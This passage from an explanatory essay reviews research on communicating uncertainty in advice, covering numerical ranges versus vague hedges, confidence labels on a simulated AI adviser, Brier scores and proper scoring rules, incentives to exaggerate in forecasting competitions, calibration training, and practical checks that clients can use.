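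In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people are more likely to follow a numerical forecast if it comes with a range. The 17,615 participants in 12 studies first made their own forecast, usually of a sports result. Some then saw only an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's.

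In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it included a range, though the difference was not always significant. If ranges had no effect, at least 11 of 12 studies would favor them only about three times in 1,000. Ranges may increase trust in advice by showing people when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, a fan who guessed 70 points can see that 70 is well outside the range.

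In ten of the studies, however, the adviser was a statistical model. Participants may accept a range from a model but expect a human expert to know the answer. Sports fans also know that favourites sometimes lose, so a definite prediction may sound more naive to them than a definite diagnosis would to a patient with a rash.

### Ranges and vague hedges

Official statistics are a harder test, since many readers do not expect a published figure to be uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that compared numerical ranges with vague statements of uncertainty. In the first experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read that the number could be anywhere from 1,413,000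 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table shows the average effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone:

| Readers' judgment | Range added | Vague statement added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
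| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, about 71% of the people who saw no hedge trusted the figure more than a typical reader of the vague statement did, and 56% trusted it more than a typical reader of the range did.

Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, because readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked. An adviser's livelihood depends more on trust in the source, which stayed almost the same when readers saw a range. The vague statement probably did more damage because it left readers to guess how wrong the figure might be.

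Small differences in wording also affected trust. In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly lower trust in the figure. Giving the same range without the 116,000 did lower trust, and so did writing "±99,000". The phrase "an estimated 116,000" did not lower trust, but only because readers did not notice that it expressed uncertainty.

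In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range did not significantly change how uncertain the unemployment figure seemed to participants. They may not have known what margin of error is normal for unemployment figures. An adviser who gives a range may therefore need to say whether it is unusually wide.

Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, another as "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as other readers did. They already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, so the result may not apply to an adviser clients have just met.

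Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that ranges had similar effects in a study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that vague statements lowered trust in both, and that the participants came from 12 countries.

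The wider literature also suggests that admitting uncertainty does little to reduce trust in a source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of these studies used fictitious communicators, however, and someone about to hand over their savings may react more strongly than someone rating an invented scientist.

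The effect of admitting uncertainty on trust may also depend on the reason for the doubt. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a similarly small negative effect (−0.12).

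### Do experts gain by voicing doubt?

In three experiments published in 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala found that experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. They argued that people expect experts to sound sure and amateurs to sound unsure, so a restaurant critic who admits doubt is surprising, as is an amateur who is certain. Surprised readers pay more attention, which, they argued, makes the message more persuasive.

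A larger test did not reproduce this finding. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second experiment, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations. Certainty also seemed to help non-experts, but by only 0.10, which could be chance. Varying the reason the recommender gave for being sure or unsure did not significantly change the effect of certainty.

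The replication was a registered report, which makes it better evidence than the original. Its result fits Gaertig and Simmons's distinction, since the recommenders expressed doubt about their own opinion, not about an event that nobody could predict. But the penalty for uncertainty was small. A typical reader of the expert who sounded certain was more persuaded than about 61% of those who read the uncertain one.

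### A machine adviser with adjustable confidence

Human advisers differ in many ways besides calibration, but with a simulated machine adviser, researchers can give everyone the same advice and decide in advance how sure it will sound. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, did this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle. They then saw a suggestion from what appeared to be an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that exactly half were right.

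The labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, where the system was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. They were miscalibrated on seven, where it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. On the other five, it was moderately confident. The suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were well calibrated, and by 2 points, which could be chance, when they were miscalibrated.

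Miscalibrated confidence labels led people to give up correct answers for wrong suggestions made with high confidence. People also tended to keep their own wrong answers when the system gave the right one with low confidence. An adviser who is too modest can therefore also do harm, because clients may ignore good advice.

The 20-point gain is probably more than any real adviser could achieve. To give high labels to every right answer and low labels to every wrong one, an adviser would have to know which answers were wrong, and an adviser who knew that would not give those answers. Participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with miscalibrated labels may have been harder.

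People's ratings of the system's usefulness depended much more on how sure it sounded than on whether it was calibrated. On a four-point scale, they rated suggestions 2.48 when confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low, a difference of 0.61. Ratings of calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions differed by only 0.12. An honest adviser who says "low confidence" therefore helps clients avoid mistakes but seems less useful to them.

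Fregosi and colleagues mention a contrary result by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI system look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This is plausible, since people usually give advice too little weight, and extra confidence might make up for that. But it also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it would help only if the adviser is usually right.

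Hedged language in chatbot answers has a drawback similar to that of vague statements about statistics. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. General warnings may do even less to help people decide when to use a chatbot. In an experiment on health questions in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings lowered trust in chatbots, but people who saw them were about as confident as everyone else that they could make that decision.

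### How to state a doubt

These findings suggest that advisers should present doubt as a feature of the question, put a number on it, and also give a best guess. A surveyor valuing a house could say, "My best estimate is £300,000, and there is a 75% chance that it will sell for between £280,000 and £320,000." This should reduce the owner's trust less than "I'm not sure, but I think about £300,000", and it gives the owner more information than "probably about £300,000, though it could be higher or lower".

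Finer distinctions, such as saying "a 57% chance" instead of "57% confident", may help advisers only a little. In five experiments, Woo found that people paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty they faced.

The rule will not work equally well with every client. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies of environmental health risks, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, women with more education were more accepting of a graph with a confidence interval, but it confused women with less education and lowered their trust. An adviser might do better to tell such clients that three in four houses like theirs sell for between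 £280,000 and £320,000.

Clients' existing beliefs may also affect how they react to uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration did not change their reaction. But in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that the reaction depended on whether the evidence fitted people's beliefs. They had predicted that uncertainty would reduce trust more when people already agreed with the evidence. If that prediction is right, a client who has set his heart on a house may react worst to hearing that its value is uncertain.

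Admitting uncertainty can also lose a sale for advisers who earn money only when a client says yes, because a client can trust the adviser and still turn down the proposal. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), people who learned that the evidence for a new medicine was uncertain thought it less effective and were less willing to take it. Turning down the medicine may be the right decision for the patient.

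Admitting uncertainty may help an adviser keep people's trust when things later go wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people read a message from a government representative about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then learned that the vaccines were less effective than they had been told. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose message had included uncertainty.

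## How can calibration be taught and rewarded?

Clients who prefer the more confident adviser give advisers a reason to sound confident. Rewarding calibration requires someone to record advisers' forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

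Take advisers A and B, who each got 12 forecasts out of 20 right, with A saying "90%" every time and B saying "60%":

A's score = (12 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.33

B's score = (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 20 = 0.24

B does better. A would have scored 0.25 by saying "50%" every time, which takes no knowledge at all.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split the Brier score into three parts:

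Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities an adviser stated and how often those forecasts came true. Resolution measures discrimination between likely and unlikely cases. Variability reflects how hard the questions are, and it is 0.24 for everyone in this table, all of whom were right 12 times out of 20:

| What the adviser says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
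|---|---|---|---|
| Always "90%" (A) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always "60%" (B) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| "70%" on ten forecasts (7 right), "50%" on ten (5 right) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| "99%" and "80%" on the same two groups | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The adviser in the last row has the same resolution as the one above but exaggerates so much that their score is nearly as bad as A's.

### Why honesty gets the best score

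Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's report, q, does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Someone who believes 60% therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying "60%" and 0.33 for saying "90%". Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

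Many natural scoring rules are not proper. If a firm penalized its forecasters by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for saying "100%". Counting correct calls isn't proper either, because "60%" and "100%" earn the same credit. Among the proper rules, the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme overconfidence the most, giving an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who says "100%" and is wrong.

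### When only the winner gets a prize

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts if each forecaster's reward depends on their own score. Many organisations instead rank forecasters and reward the best. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can encourage exaggeration when two forecasters predict one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both say what they think, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning, as she sees it, to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets only slightly worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18. The rival can then exaggerate too, by saying 97%.

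Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. This can make well-calibrated people look overconfident, so some of the overconfidence that Radzevick and Moore saw among competing advisers may have been tactical. A client who knows how much the forecasters are exaggerating can correct for it and still end up with calibrated beliefs, but few clients know this.

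Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data-science website, to predict the results of the US college basketball championship. Witkowski and colleagues quote him explaining that he modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Forecasters can also exaggerate without planning to. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how people who happen to exaggerate can rise to the top of a ranking, and how others may learn to exaggerate by treating a flawed score as feedback. Common scoring rules also discourage forecasters from sharing information.

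Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest forecasts do not always give the best chance of winning, even over many questions. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event is 90% likely to go a certain way, while her rivals know nothing and always say "50%". If she says "90%", she beats them when more than 70% of the events go as she expects. If she says "70%", more than 60% is enough. She therefore improves her chances by sounding less sure than she is, much as a football team with a big lead avoids risks.

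With 32 questions, though, she would win over 99.9% of the time by being honest, so dishonesty barely helps her and considerably harms anyone relying on her forecasts. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest when each thinks they could win and neither is sure how good the other is.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone decide the winner. Their solution is to add chance. With two forecasters, each one's probability of winning the prize is:

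½ + ½ × (rival's squared error − own squared error)

In their example, the forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says "95%". On a single question, though, the prize is nearly a coin toss, so it often goes to the worse forecaster. If there are many independent questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most, which makes the best forecaster almost certain to win. A firm with its own advisers can more simply pay each of them a bonus based on their own score.

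### Can people learn calibration?

Weather forecasters can learn to be well calibrated. The US National Weather Service has published the chance of rain nationwide since 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also well calibrated. All three groups find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning gets 365 results a year, while a lawyer who advises on company mergers might get three.

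Political events are harder to predict than rain, but the Good Judgment Project, a team that included Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, showed that a short course can help people forecast them. The project competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed.

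In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned participants to no training, training in thinking through scenarios, or training in probability. The training took about 45 minutes. Participants in the probability training learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Participants also worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams.

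Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course helped more. Among people who answered more than 30 questions, those with probability training had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those without it in the project's four successive years. An adviser who is right 75% of the time but says "89%" would get a 10% improvement by saying "75%" instead, which is a large improvement for less than an hour of training.

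The course reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Participants were least well calibrated when they said "100%". Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time. The participants were also unusually willing learners, since they needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests before they could start. A sales team whose manager sends them on a course might gain less.

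Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but this may be because keen people are both more accurate and more inclined to update.

### Training that did not carry over

Calibration training on general knowledge may do little for people's judgment in their own field, so a single general course may not give companies the improvement they want. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* with 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students. Participants gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer to questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses. One group then received feedback on their overconfidence. Their ranges had contained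 the answer 42% of the time before the feedback, and this rose to 59% on a new set of general questions. On questions about petroleum engineering it was 50%, about the same as for people who had received no feedback. The trained group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, by Kelly and Mandel (2024), suggests that some courses teach people to sound less sure without teaching them when they should be less sure. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. Before and after it, they estimated the populations of cities by giving ranges they were 90% sure were right, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was bigger.

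On the ranges, the analysts started very overconfident and improved a great deal. On the true-or-false questions, they started underconfident and became more so. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final figure is near zero because overconfidence on one task offset underconfidence on the other, so it doesn't show near-perfect calibration. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other.

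The study had no control group, so practice could explain some of the change, and the tests came only days after the course. Still, the result is a useful warning that a course that lowers everybody's confidence helps the overconfident and harms the rest. Employers should measure whether their staff are overconfident or underconfident before sending them on one.

Newer trials have had mixed results. Martin and Mandel's *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which some participants got a score after each question and were told whether they were over- or underconfident overall. This feedback did not improve their calibration. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice's *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) reports a study of 153 business students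 who each made 52 forecasts of American football results over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly improved calibration and accuracy, and there were signs that general training could carry over to a new subject.

A score plausibly helps people who also learn a method for improving it, such as starting an estimate from how often similar events happen. The Good Judgment Project taught this method and then gave people months to use it.

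### Keeping and publishing records

A forecast can be scored only if it names an event, a date and a probability, as in "there is a 70% chance that late deliveries will halve by June". An organisation that dates these forecasts and keeps them in a file nobody can edit prevents advisers from misremembering them as more accurate than they were. If someone other than the adviser keeps the file, it also stops a swindler from showing each client only the correct predictions.

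Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recommend tournaments as a way to find out who is accurate about which topics. A published score can mislead, however, because an adviser can earn an excellent one by forecasting only easy things, such as whether the sun will rise. Participants in the Good Judgment Project could choose their questions, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

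A record also has to be long enough. Adviser A's bolder forecasts earn a better Brier score than B's whenever more than three quarters of them come true. If each forecast has a 60% chance of being right, this happens by luck quite often in a short record:

| Forecasts scored | Chance that overconfident A scores better than calibrated B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |

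Good forecasters can score badly on a single question. One tournament question asked whether a government's forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The project's trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Their forecasts may still have been reasonable, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

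Published records influence clients, as in Cooper and colleagues' investment game, but public ratings do not stop tournament chess players from overrating themselves. An organisation that publishes scores is therefore more likely to see clients choose better than to see advisers become humbler. It should also avoid giving all the rewards to the adviser with the best score, or it will recreate the contest that Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed.

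### Hiring on evidence of skill

An employer who wants a calibrated adviser can test candidates with a work sample, in which they do a piece of the job. For example, a firm hiring a market analyst could ask each candidate for probabilities on 20 questions that will have answers within a month, then compute their Brier scores.

The Good Judgment Project was in effect a very long work sample. After the first year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. These forecasters did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their success had been luck. For forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question, they scored 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better, against 0.14 for trained people in ordinary teams and 0.18 for trained people working alone. Selection does not explain all the difference, because these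 "superforecasters" also worked with one another and updated each forecast far more often. But a year's results evidently identified people who were worth choosing.

Interviews give overconfident candidates a better chance to impress, as Ronay and colleagues found in their study of consultants. A structured interview limits this advantage. The interviewer asks every candidate the same questions in the same order, scores each answer against a guide written beforehand, and adds up the scores before forming an overall opinion. A firm manner can still raise each score a little, but it can't make up for a question the candidate failed to answer.

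Test scores can also replace impressions altogether, which worked well when Weidmann and colleagues chose managers that way.

### Asking advisers to commit themselves

Moore and Bazerman suggest inviting people to bet on their claims, for example through a contingent contract, in which part of the payment depends on the result. The UK government's Behavioural Insights Team began with such a bet. Its first head, David Halpern, won over sceptics by promising to disband the team after two years if it returned less than ten times its cost.

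Suppose a homeowner offers an estate agent a choice between a flat fee of £6,000 and a fee of £3,000 plus £5,000 if the house sells by June for at least an agreed price. The agent should expect more from the second fee only if they think the chance of such a sale is above 60%. An agent who says "it will certainly sell" but privately thinks the chance is even would expect £5,500 from the second fee and should take the flat fee, which would reveal that the confidence was false.

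A sincerely overconfident agent will choose the second fee, but then the owner pays only £3,000 if the house doesn't sell. The test can give the wrong result for an honest agent who expects the house to sell but can't afford a bad month. Without the agreed minimum price, the agent could earn the bonus by selling the house cheaply.

Asking "How sure are you, and what would change your mind?" takes much less effort. The first half asks for a number, which someone can later check, in place of a tone of voice. Van Zant's experiment suggests that the client should ask about the event, not about the adviser's ability to predict it. Moore and Bazerman add that people who seem extremely sure of one answer may be less sure when asked how likely each of several answers is. A homeowner could therefore ask for the chance that the house will sell for under £280,000, for £280,000 to £320,000, and for more.

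The second half of the question asks advisers how they could be wrong, and the evidence that this improves calibration is mixed. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which thinking of opposing reasons helped, but also one that found little support for asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess. The answer is still useful to the client, because an adviser who says "I'd change my mind if the survey found damp" has told the client what to check next.

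### What an advice seeker can do alone

Most clients cannot run a tournament, but they can do smaller versions of the same things. The table orders these from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Typical cost | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how likely the result is, as a number | Seconds | Whether the adviser will make a definite claim |
| Ask what would change the adviser's mind | A minute | What to check next |
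| Write down the answer and the date | A minute | Later, whether the adviser was right |
| Ask how often similar cases turn out well | A few minutes | A starting point for judging the adviser's number |
| Ask about something the client already knows for certain | A few minutes | Some idea of skill, without waiting |
| Look for results that somebody else recorded | An hour | The adviser's past accuracy |
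| Ask another adviser who hasn't heard the first opinion | An afternoon or a fee | Whether an independent person agrees |
| Tie part of the fee to the result | A negotiation, and perhaps a higher fee | How sure the adviser privately is |

Asking about similar cases is probably the most worthwhile of the easy checks, because the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to do the same. If an adviser says that a new café has a 90% chance of lasting five years, and about half of similar cafés do, the client can ask what makes this one different. Raising the estimate from 50% to 90% requires evidence nine times as likely to appear for a café that will last five years as for one that will close sooner. A good location alone is unlikely to be such strong evidence.

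For small decisions, the first few checks are enough. Looking for a second opinion is worth an afternoon before remortgaging, but not before hiring a plumber to fix a tap.

All these methods work best when results come quickly and clearly, but much important advice can't be checked that way. The tournament questions were open for 102 days on average, while a pension adviser's forecast may take 30 years to prove right or wrong. Clients can ask such advisers for shorter-term forecasts, such as how likely the fund is to beat a cheap index fund over the next two years. But skill at short forecasts may not carry over to long ones, and luck has a large effect on two-year returns.

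Advice about what to do is even harder to score. If a client settles out of court because her lawyer was 80% sure she would lose, there will be no verdict to compare with that estimate.
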